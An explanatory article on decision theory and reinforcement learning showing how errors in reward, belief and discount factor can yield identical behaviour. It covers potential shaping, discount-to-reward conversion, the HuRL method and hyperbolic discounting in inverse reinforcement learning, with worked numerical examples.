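# When errors of discounting, belief and reward produce identical behaviour

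## What are the three errors, and what counts as identical behaviour?

Researchers in economics, psychology and artificial intelligence often model a decision-maker as an agent that maximises expected discounted reward. A reward function gives the immediate value of each action, a belief gives the probability of each consequence, and a discount factor reduces the weight of a reward for every step of delay. Any of these parts can be wrong. The agent may want the wrong things, believe false things about the world, or care too little about the future. Different errors can lead to exactly the same choices, so an observer who sees only those choices may be unable to tell which part is wrong.

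### The model

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

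The state value V is the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards, after discounting:

V(s) = E[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The action value Q is the same total for an agent that takes a particular action first and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. If the agent will choose the best action from then on, V(s′) is simply the largest action value in s′. Substituting this gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

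Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,·).

An action's value, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best value that can follow it. Since Q appears on both sides of the equation, one way to solve it is to start from any guess, compute the right-hand side, and repeat with the result as the new guess. Each round shrinks the largest error in the guess to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge on a single solution. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in each state.

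This equation adds the agent's reward and multiplies future values by both its discount factor and its probabilities. Any of the three can make the value of waiting low.

### Three components, three errors

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, describe an agent by these three components: an immediate utility function, a belief and a discount factor. They call the triple the agent's "knowledge" and compare it with a correct triple. (Their utilities and beliefs may depend on the agent's whole history, not just its current state, but this doesn't affect the definitions.) Each component can differ from its correct value, which gives three kinds of error.

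- A reward error is planning with a reward function that differs from the correct one. Tětek and colleagues call such an agent misaligned, and measure the error by the largest gap between the two functions.
- A belief error is planning with transition probabilities that differ from the true ones. The agent is then "ignorant", and the measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event at the next step.
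- An impatience error is planning with a discount factor lower than the correct one. Tětek and colleagues concentrate on this direction because agents that ought to optimise for the long term will more often fall short of it than overshoot.

They also derive bounds on how much value each error can cost.

"Correct" has a slightly different meaning in each case. A belief is correct if it matches how the world works. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone with a mislabelled map, whose goal may be fine but whose model of the world is wrong. A reward function or a discount factor can't be checked against the world in this way, so the standard has to come from somewhere else. Tětek and colleagues take it from human values, while an economist might take it from a person's own considered preferences.

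An agent can also have all three components right and still fail to optimise, which is a fourth kind of deviation. Tětek and colleagues define an ε-optimizer as an agent that chooses an action whose value is at most ε below that of the best available action.

The same scheme covers many human biases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) sorts them by the part of the Bellman equation that each one changes. People who overestimate their control over chance events plan with the wrong transition probabilities. Loss aversion changes the rewards, short-sightedness lowers the discount factor, and random mistakes replace the maximum with a noisy choice. But people sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment. To model this, Chan and colleagues had to change how rewards add up over time, which is not a reward error, a belief error or simple impatience.

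### One choice, three agents

Suppose an agent can take a prize of 1 now or wait one step for a prize of 1.2. The correct discount factor is 0.9, the larger prize is certain to arrive, and waiting carries no penalty. Taking the prize now is worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the agent should wait.

Now consider three agents, each with one error and everything else correct.

| Error | What the agent gets wrong | Value of waiting |
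|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Uses γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 |
| Belief | Thinks the prize arrives with probability 8/9 instead of 1 | 0.9 × 8/9 × 1.2 = 0.96 |
| Reward | Feels a cost of 0.12 on declining the immediate prize | −0.12 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.96 |

All three value waiting at 0.96, which is less than 1, so they take the smaller prize. The three values are exactly equal, since 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 and 1.08 − 0.12 = 0.96.

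The agents still differ in what would correct them. Proof that the prize will arrive would correct the agent with the false belief but not the other two.

Another agent has no error in its reward, belief or discount factor. It values waiting at 1.08 but takes the 1 by mistake. It gives up 0.08, so in this choice it is a 0.08-optimizer. An observer who watches only one choice sees the same behaviour as before, even though this agent values waiting more than taking the 1.

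### Grades of sameness

Whether two agents behave identically depends on what we compare. The loosest standard is that both agents have the same optimal action or actions in every state. The three agents in the table meet this standard, and so does a much more impatient agent with γ = 0.5, which values waiting at only 0.6.

A stricter standard looks at how often an agent makes each choice. Real agents are rarely perfectly consistent, and researchers often model them as softmax agents (also called Boltzmann-rational), which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

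π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b in the state. The constant β sets how closely the agent follows its values. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect maximisation. With β = 10, each of the three agents in the table takes the immediate prize about 60% of the time. The agent with γ = 0.5 takes it about 98% of the time, and a softmax agent with no other error about 31% of the time. An observer with enough repetitions could therefore tell the very impatient agent from the other three, but could not separate those three from one another.

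The noise need not be a mistake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same formula for an agent that always picks its best option, but whose rewards include small random shocks that the observer cannot see. Models also differ in how the agent plans. In some, it plans as if its later choices will be optimal. In others, it allows for its own later noise, which means replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed version. Both give the same numbers in the prize example, because the agent has no decisions left after the first step.

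Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between action values. If an agent received an extra 5 at the first step whichever action it took, its values would be 6 and 5.96 instead of 1 and 0.96, but it would choose each action with the same probability. The strictest standard requires the action values themselves to match, so it would count the agents with and without the extra 5 as different. The three agents in the table meet even this standard, because each values taking the prize at 1, waiting at 0.96, and collecting the larger prize, once it is there, at 1.2.

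In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved exactly how much the reward function can vary under each standard when the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

| What stays the same | Changes of reward that preserve it |
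|---|---|
| Action values | Next-state redistribution: changing how the reward depends on the next state while keeping each action's expected reward the same |
| Softmax probabilities | Next-state redistribution and potential shaping: adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any function Φ of states |
| Optimal actions | Any change that leaves the same actions on top in every state |

The extra 5 is a case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −5 in the first state and 0 elsewhere.

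Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a standard that is stricter than matching optimal actions but looser than matching softmax probabilities. It requires two reward functions to rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. Doubling every reward keeps this ranking. It also doubles the gap between the two action values, so with β still at 10, the agents in the table would take the immediate prize about 69% of the time instead of 60%. The full ranking matters to anyone who optimises a reward imperfectly, since they may end up with a policy well below the best.

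### Working backwards from behaviour

These distinctions matter most in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, though economists had long worked on a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. Any IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. According to Skalse and Abate, most methods assume either an optimal agent or one of the two kinds of softmax agent.

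Rawat and Rust write the policy as a function of the discount factor, the reward and the belief, and point out that this function has no inverse without further restrictions. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten free probabilities, while the reward function has twenty numbers, the transition probabilities add another 180, and the discount factor adds one.

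Analysts often get around this problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs are true and its discount factor is known, then attributing any remaining differences in behaviour to the reward. For the three prize agents, this approach could assign each one a penalty of 0.12 for declining, which would be correct for only one of them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, likewise warns that when a model omits relevant states, the reward it learns can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. Inferring beliefs involves the same difficulty, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly revealed by its behaviour.

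The alternative is to infer everything at once and accept several answers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using a softmax agent that could hold false beliefs and could discount in a way that makes it abandon its own plans. In one case, the agent walks to a vegetarian cafe by a long route when a shorter one leads past a doughnut shop. It may be avoiding temptation. But if the neighbourhood's noodle shop is closed, the agent may equally have wanted noodles and not known about the closure, or it may be moving mostly at random. Evans and colleagues found that a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

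### Identical in which environment?

Each of these equivalences holds in a specified environment. The three prize agents behave identically when the prize is 1.2, the delay is one step and there is nothing new to learn, but changing the prize or delay, or giving them new information, can make them behave differently. Rawat and Rust also note that reward functions that produce the same policy under one set of transition probabilities can produce different policies under another.

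A small change to the example shows this. Take two agents that both believe the larger prize will arrive with probability 8/9. The first is the agent from the table. The second gets 0.1 less reward for waiting if the prize arrives and 0.8 more if it does not. Under their shared belief, this difference averages to zero, since 8/9 × 0.1 equals 1/9 × 0.8. Both agents value waiting at 0.96, so no observer could distinguish them by their choices in this situation. Then both learn that the prize is certain. The first now values waiting at 1.08 and waits, while the second values it at 1.08 − 0.1 = 0.98 and still takes the 1.

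## How can a change of discount factor be written as a change of reward?

In the prize example, an agent with γ = 0.8 values waiting as much as an agent with the correct γ of 0.9 whose reward for declining the immediate prize is lower by 0.12. In every MDP, any change of discount factor can be written as a change of reward, as long as both discount factors are below 1. The size of the reward change depends on the value of the states that each action leads to. This conversion is closely related to potential shaping, which changes the reward and keeps the discount factor fixed.

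### Potential shaping

The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed shaping in 1938 as a way to teach animals complex behaviour by rewarding simpler steps, according to *Reward Shaping* (course notes, updated March 2025). Designers of reinforcement-learning agents similarly add extra rewards when the reward for finishing a task comes too late or too rarely to learn from. But badly chosen extra rewards can distract the agent from the task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task with a bonus for getting closer to the goal. An agent could move back and forth between two neighbouring cells and collect bonuses worth about 2.0 after discounting, roughly what it would get for reaching the goal.

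Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping avoids this problem. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities.

To prove this, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

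The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect this amount, because it depends only on where the path starts. So the value of every policy from s₀ shifts by −Φ(s₀), and each action value Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The differences between action values in a state do not change, so the best action stays the same.

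If the task ends after a finite number of steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, so the potential has to be 0 in every terminal state, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In the prize example, suppose the final state has a potential of 1 and all other states have 0. For the agent with the correct γ of 0.9, taking the small prize is then worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while waiting is worth 0.9 × (1.2 + 0.9) = 1.89. The agent takes the small prize, although it would have waited without the shaping.

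A similar theorem is more than two decades older. *Reward Shaping* credits it to Evan Porteus, who called it the transformation method. His *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1975) considers ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition to the reward without the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leads to suboptimal behaviour for some transition probabilities and some original reward. This matters to a designer who knows nothing about the environment and wants an addition that is always safe. In a particular environment, other additions can also be harmless, since the set of harmless changes that Skalse and colleagues found for a given task is larger.

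The original proof of the converse assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves it under a weaker assumption. For example, the designer of a grid world may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent cannot jump across the grid. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition here, provided that whenever two states could follow the current one, two different actions could lead to them.

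### From one discount factor to another

Now consider an agent with reward R and discount factor γ₁, and let V and Q be its optimal state and action values. We want a reward R′ that gives an agent with a different discount factor, γ₂, the same action values. The answer is

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + (γ₁ − γ₂) E[V(s′)],

where the average runs over the possible next states. The correction is the gap between the two discount factors multiplied by the expected value of the next state.

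To check this, put the first agent's action values into the second agent's Bellman equation. The largest action value in s′ is V(s′), so the right-hand side becomes

R(s,a) + (γ₁ − γ₂) E[V(s′)] + γ₂ E[V(s′)] = R(s,a) + γ₁ E[V(s′)] = Q(s,a).

The terms with γ₂ cancel, so Q solves the second agent's equation as well.

The match is exact because that equation has no other solution when γ₂ is below 1. As in the previous section, recomputing the right-hand side multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of action values by at most γ₂. Recomputing leaves a solution unchanged, so the gap between two solutions cannot shrink and must be 0. *Some Bounds for Discounted Sequential Decision Processes* (Porteus, 1971) cites a 1967 paper by Denardo for this contraction property. The argument fails at γ₂ = 1 in a task that never ends, because adding the same constant to every action value then gives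 another solution.

In the prize example, γ₁ is 0.8 and γ₂ is 0.9. Waiting leads to a state worth 1.2, so the correction is (0.8 − 0.9) × 1.2 = −0.12, as in the table in the previous section. Taking either the small or the large prize ends the task, so the next state is worth 0 and the reward needs no correction.

An observer who assumes too high a discount factor will therefore mistake impatience for a dislike of reaching valuable states. The apparent penalty on an action grows with the value of the state it leads to. If the observer assumes too low a discount factor, the agent seems to enjoy reaching such states for their own sake. In the extreme case γ₂ = 0, the corrected reward is R + γ₁E[V(s′)], which is Q. An agent that cares only about immediate reward will behave like a far-sighted one if that reward includes the expected discounted value of what follows.

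The same derivation works for a softmax agent that accounts for the noise in its later choices when it plans, if the smoothed value replaces V.

But the conversion does not preserve the value of every policy. Suppose the agent in the prize example can also walk away from the larger prize after waiting for it, or take a penalty of 0.05 at the start and leave with nothing. Waiting and then walking away is worth 0 to the impatient agent, which is better than the penalty, but −0.12 to the patient agent with the corrected reward, which is worse. The two agents therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, even though their action values are identical, because action values assume the best choice at every later step. Equal action values would guarantee the same ranking of all policies if the agents shared a discount factor and belief, but they do not guarantee it when the discount factors differ.

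Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same limitation when the discount factor can vary with the state and action. Exactly one MDP with a fixed discount factor has an optimal value function that matches the true utility of the optimal policy, but the values it gives suboptimal policies can differ from their true utility.

For a fixed policy, subtracting the Bellman equations at two discount factors gives a Bellman equation for the difference between the two value functions. The reward in that equation is computed from the next state's value under the lower discount factor. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) uses this to split a long-term value function into a short-term one and a series of differences, which an agent can learn in parallel.

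### The advantage as a reward

The discount-to-reward formula also consists of two shaping steps, both with V as the potential. The first step adds the shaping term at γ₁, which is γ₁E[V(s′)] − V(s). The second subtracts the shaping term at γ₂, which is γ₂E[V(s′)] − V(s). The V(s) terms cancel, leaving (γ₁ − γ₂)E[V(s′)]. The table shows the rewards in the prize example at each stage.

| Action | Original reward | After adding shaping at 0.8 | After removing shaping at 0.9 |
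|---|---|---|---|
| Take the prize of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Collect the prize of 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The discount factor changes between the two steps, and the middle column shows why this does not affect behaviour. After the first step, the reward is R + γ₁E[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals Q(s,a) − V(s). This is the action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage.

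If the reward is the advantage, no action has a reward above 0, so no policy can have a value above 0. An agent that always picks an action with advantage 0 gets a total of 0. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, wherever the actions lead and however heavily the agent discounts. Since the next state always has an optimal value of 0, each action's value is its immediate reward, and the same actions are optimal at every discount factor and under every belief.

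An agent with the rewards in the middle column will take the small prize whether γ is 0.8 or 0.99, and whether it thinks the larger prize is certain or impossible. This holds only if the advantage is a fixed number for each state and action. If the agent instead receives R + γ₁V(s′) − V(s), which depends on the actual next state, changing its beliefs will change the reward it expects.

People who train AI systems may be producing advantage rewards without meaning to. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that learn a reward function from human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. These methods usually assume that people prefer the stretch with more total reward. If people actually prefer the stretch with better decisions, the methods learn an approximation of the advantage. Knox and colleagues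 argue that this helps explain why the methods work well even though their assumption about people's preferences is poor.

Treating a learned approximation of the advantage as a reward does no harm if its highest value is 0 in every state. Otherwise, the harm depends on how much reward the agent can collect by looping back to the same state. A small positive error around a loop could make it worthwhile to keep circling.

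### Lowering the discount factor on purpose

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used the discount-to-reward formula to speed up learning. Tasks with a high discount factor are hard to learn, because the agent has to work out how each action affects rewards many steps later. A lower discount factor makes the task easier but can change the optimal policy. Their method, HuRL, lowers the discount factor and makes up for it in the reward. It replaces the original reward r and discount factor γ with

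r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)] and γ̃ = λγ.

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, and h is a heuristic guess at the optimal value V. Since γ − λγ = (1 − λ)γ, this is the formula above with h in place of V. If h equals V, solving the easier task also solves the original one at any λ. With λ = 1 the agent faces the original task, and with λ = 0 it only has to maximise its immediate reward. Cheng and colleagues show that HuRL is equivalent to shaping with h at γ and then lowering the discount factor to λγ, apart from a further shaping term at the lower factor.

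Nobody knows V before solving the task, so the accuracy of the guess h matters. Adding a constant to h does no harm, because it changes the reward of every action equally. If the best such shift brings h within ε of V everywhere, the loss due to the guess is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 30, so a guess accurate to within 0.01 causes a loss of at most about 0.3. HuRL can raise λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent depends less on the guess as it gains experience.

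A chain of ten states shows the difference between good and bad guesses. The agent starts in state 3 and can move left or right. The two ends are absorbing, so it cannot leave them. Moving left from state 2 gives a reward of 0.1. Moving right from state 4 gives a penalty of 0.2, which the agent must take before it can reach any reward further right. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to always move right. With λ = 0.5, the working discount factor falls to 0.45, and without a correction (h = 0) the agent becomes very short-sighted.

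Cheng and colleagues then tried two guesses. The agent still failed to find the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 when the guess was the value function of this short-sighted policy, but it reached optimal performance when the guess was the value function of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values follow the same trend along the chain as V, and the correction depends on differences in value between states.

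Cheng and colleagues also tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each. In one, a robot arm received −1 at every step until it reached a target, and the heuristic used the distance to the target. With HuRL, the arm trained at a discount factor of 0.45 instead of 0.9 and reached the best performance much faster than with the alternatives. The standard learning algorithm performed poorly, on its own and with ordinary shaping. For the other four tasks, they fitted the heuristic h to about 500,000 steps of data from 50 earlier policies of mixed quality. HuRL learned much faster in most of these tasks, but the gain was minor on HalfCheetah, a running task, and it may have settled on a worse solution in a swimming task.

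HuRL had the earlier data and plain learning did not, so a fairer comparison is with agents that had first learned to imitate those policies. HuRL kept its advantage over these agents too. Lowering the discount factor without the correction did not improve on them, so a shorter horizon was not enough by itself. The correction also needed the shorter horizon. On a hopping task with γ = 0.999, the best λ was about 0.95, and raising it above 0.98 made performance worse. If we measure the horizon as 1/(1 − γ), a λ of 0.95 shortens it from 1,000 steps to about 20.

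HuRL also performed better than the standard algorithm on eight of 16 video games and about as well on most of the others. Cheng and colleagues used the same settings for every game, so tuning them for each game might have improved these results.

Ordinary shaping with the same heuristics made the robots learn more slowly than no shaping, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to shaping changing the scale of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm is sensitive, and not letting the algorithm take advantage of a shorter horizon.

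A harmless change of reward can still affect learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on a common class of learning algorithms as adding Φ to their initial action values. The initial values therefore matter even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V, so that the immediate reward already identified the best action. Agents with initial action values of −1 or 1 failed to converge within 100,000 training steps, while those that started at 0 converged quickly.

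Setting the potential to zero in terminal states can also cause problems during learning. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, stepping into lava ends the episode. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal gets about +0.5 for stepping into lava and only about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The extra rewards cancel over a whole episode, but PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, learns from the rewards of single steps and short stretches, so the paper predicts more deaths early in training.

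Two recent methods share some of HuRL's aims. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) also starts from imperfect heuristic rewards, but tries to make the agent outperform a policy trained on them. It does not guarantee reaching the optimal policy, whereas HuRL returns to the original task as λ approaches 1. In *Q(γ_H)* (2026), an agent learns action values at several discount factors and moves from shorter to longer horizons as it becomes more confident. This helps most when a good horizon is hard to choose in advance, and helps little when a single discount factor already works well.

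### Why the correction must be recomputed

The correction contains V, which depends on the original reward, the transition probabilities and γ₁, so changing any of these can change the correction. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a separate heuristic for each robot task and each game. A false belief can also be written as a change of reward, and that correction depends on V too.

In the prize example, suppose the larger prize is 1.5 but takes two steps to arrive. The impatient agent values waiting at 0.8² × 1.5 = 0.96, so it still takes the immediate prize of 1. The patient agent with the old penalty of 0.12 values waiting at −0.12 + 0.9² × 1.5 = 1.095, so it waits. The two agents behaved identically before and now behave differently, although neither has changed its reward function or discount factor.

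We must recompute the correction to restore the match. The first step of waiting leads to a state that the impatient agent values at 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so its penalty stays at 0.12. The second step leads to a state worth 1.5 and needs a new penalty of 0.15. With both penalties, the patient agent values waiting at −0.12 + 0.9 × (−0.15 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 0.96 and takes the immediate prize again.

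## Can hyperbolic discounting also be written as a change of reward?

Converting one discount factor into another assumes that the agent has a single discount factor. Many experiments suggest that people and other animals do not, because they discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A common model of this pattern is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. Exponential discounting, the kind used so far, gives the same reward the weight γᵗ.

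With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay multiplies the weight by 1/2, the second by 2/3 and the third by 3/4, whereas exponential discounting multiplies it by the same γ at every step.

In a fixed environment, an exponential agent with a different reward can still copy a hyperbolic agent exactly, as long as the hyperbolic agent's choices depend only on its current state. Whether they do depends on how the hyperbolic agent deals with its changes of mind.

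### Why plans change

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use this example to show how a discount function can make an agent abandon its plan. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 per day does the same. Thirty days ahead, it values the $110 at 110/7.2 ≈ 15.3 and the $100 at 100/7 ≈ 14.3. When the day comes, it values the $110 at 110/1.2 ≈ 91.7 and the $100 at 100. Economists call this change of preference time inconsistency, and it occurs even though the agent has learned nothing new and its reward function is the same.

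Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if weights depend on the delay from the present, only exponential discounting prevents the agent from switching between rewards as time passes. Write d(t) for the weight at delay t. A choice between a reward at delay t and another at delay t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). As time passes, both delays shrink, so the agent uses the ratio for a shorter delay. If the two ratios differ, some pair of rewards will make the agent switch. The ratio must therefore be the same at all delays to rule out switching for every pair. Calling it γ and setting d(0) = 1 gives d(t) = γᵗ.

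Weights can also depend on the calendar date. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and this weight does not change as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter showed that an agent is time consistent exactly when its later weights are a constant multiple of its original weights for the remaining dates. An agent can therefore weight fixed dates in any pattern and still keep to its plans. For example, it could count all rewards equally up to a known final date and ignore any after that.

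An agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time can end up with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later ones. At each step it can stop and collect a reward, which grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. It always prefers stopping at the next step to stopping now, so it never stops and never collects a reward. An agent that discounts exponentially would stop after a finite wait.

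### Three agents at the gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent at home that can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or do nothing. If it buys the membership, it can exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home. Exercise leads to a reward of 30 at the next step. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the task. The discount function is 1/(1 + t).

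At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. There is no longer a single optimal policy, because the best choice depends on when the agent does the calculation. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent, all of which reduce to the ordinary optimal agent under exponential discounting.

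- A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes the best plan from where it stands and assumes that it will follow it. It buys the membership, then goes home without exercising.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. It knows that it would not exercise, so buying is worth −1 and it stays at home.

### The exponential imitation

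To imitate the naive agent with γ = 0.9, we first need its action values. It values buying at 1, because it expects to exercise. In the gym it values exercise at −1, and at the last step it values the benefits at 30. It values going home, instead of buying or exercising, at 0.

We can then work backwards from the end. The last reward stays at 30. The reward r for exercise has to satisfy r + 0.9 × 30 = −1, so r = −28. The best option in the gym is now to go home, which is worth 0, so the reward r for buying has to satisfy r + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which gives r = 1.

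| Action | Original reward | Imitation of naive agent | Imitation of sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −28 | −28 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The imitation has the same action values as the naive agent, so its softmax probabilities also match. But they act for different reasons. The naive agent dislikes paying for a membership and buys one because it wrongly expects to use it. The imitation likes buying memberships, hates exercise much more than the naive agent does, and knows that it will go straight home. To imitate the sophisticated agent, we only have to make exercise more unpleasant.

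The same calculation works for any table of action values Q. At any γ below 1, an exponential agent with the reward

R′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max Q(s′,·)]

has Q as its action values, because adding the discounted future value back in gives Q(s,a). To reproduce a deterministic policy, we can set Q to 0 for the chosen action in each state and −1 for the others. For a softmax policy, we can use the logarithm of each action's probability divided by β. So every policy that depends only on the state is optimal, or softmax, for some reward at any discount factor we like. Finding an exponential agent that fits the behaviour is therefore no evidence that the real agent discounts exponentially.

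### When the reward has to depend on time

Skalse and Abate proved that if a task always ends within a fixed number of steps, naive and sophisticated agents can always use a policy that depends only on the state, but a resolute agent sometimes cannot. In their example, an agent in a certain state can take 2 now or 3 at the next step. If the agent starts there, it values the options at 2 and 3/2, so it takes the 2. If it starts two steps earlier, it values them at 2/3 and 3/4, so it prefers the 3. A resolute agent keeps that preference when it reaches the state, and waits for the 3.

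An exponential agent with a fixed reward for each state and action ranks the two options the same way whenever it arrives. It could match both choices only if it were indifferent between them. The solution is to let the reward depend on the time since the start:

R′(s,a,t) = R(s,a) × d(t)/γᵗ.

The exponential agent multiplies this reward by γᵗ, which leaves R(s,a) × d(t), the same quantity the resolute agent counts. Every policy therefore has the same value from the start for both agents. The resolute agent is consistent because its weights are in effect tied to fixed dates.

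In the gym, the resolute agent reaches each state at only one time, so the reward doesn't need to depend on time. An agent with γ = 0.9 and the original rewards already makes the same choices, because it values the whole plan at −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9.

### How much the reward can vary

Even an observer who knows that an agent discounts hyperbolically cannot recover its reward exactly. Skalse and Abate proved that changes to the reward they call naive and sophisticated potential shaping leave the behaviour of naive and sophisticated softmax agents unchanged, just as ordinary potential shaping does for exponential softmax agents. Two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when their action values differ by an amount Φ(s) that depends only on the state. Any function Φ is possible, but the new reward has no simple formula. It must be computed backwards from the end of the task, and it depends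 on the transition probabilities.

In the gym example, we can add 15 to the reward for buying and subtract 30 from the reward for each option available afterwards. The rewards are then 14 for buying, −46 for exercise and −30 for going home from the gym. At the start, the naive agent still values its plan at 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1. In the gym, exercise is worth −31 and going home −30, so going home is still better by 1. The sophisticated agent's behaviour does not change either.

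But the original and new rewards lead to different plans if the correct discount factor is 0.9. With the original rewards, the agent should buy and exercise, for a total of 8.9. With the new ones, this plan is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so the agent should stay at home. The new rewards add 15 for buying and subtract 30 at the next step. These changes cancel for the hyperbolic agent, which halves the loss when it is one step away, but at γ = 0.9 the loss counts as 27.

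Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises for every reward in almost any environment where the agent's actions affect where it goes, unless γ equals d(1)/d(0). In the gym example that ratio is 1/2, and at γ = 0.5 the 15 and the 30 would cancel. Even when γ equals the ratio, the problem can arise in some environments if the two discount functions differ at longer delays.

All these results require episodic environments, where every policy reaches the end within a fixed number of steps. This is partly because the hyperbolic weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so a steady reward in an endless task would have infinite value. Skalse and Abate do not characterise the ambiguity for resolute softmax agents, whose policies can depend on time.

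### What choices between dated options add

Choices between dated payments can reveal discounting that is not apparent from a single policy. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $1 at time t and $1.10 at t + 1. An exponential agent makes the same choice for every t, but some hyperbolic agents prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow and also prefer $1.10 on day 366 to $1 on day 365.

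A reward that depends on the date could also explain a preference reversal, for instance if the agent needs money today. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes this point about a classic reversal described by the economist Richard Thaler. Economists therefore have to assume limits on how rewards change over time before they can infer hyperbolic discounting.

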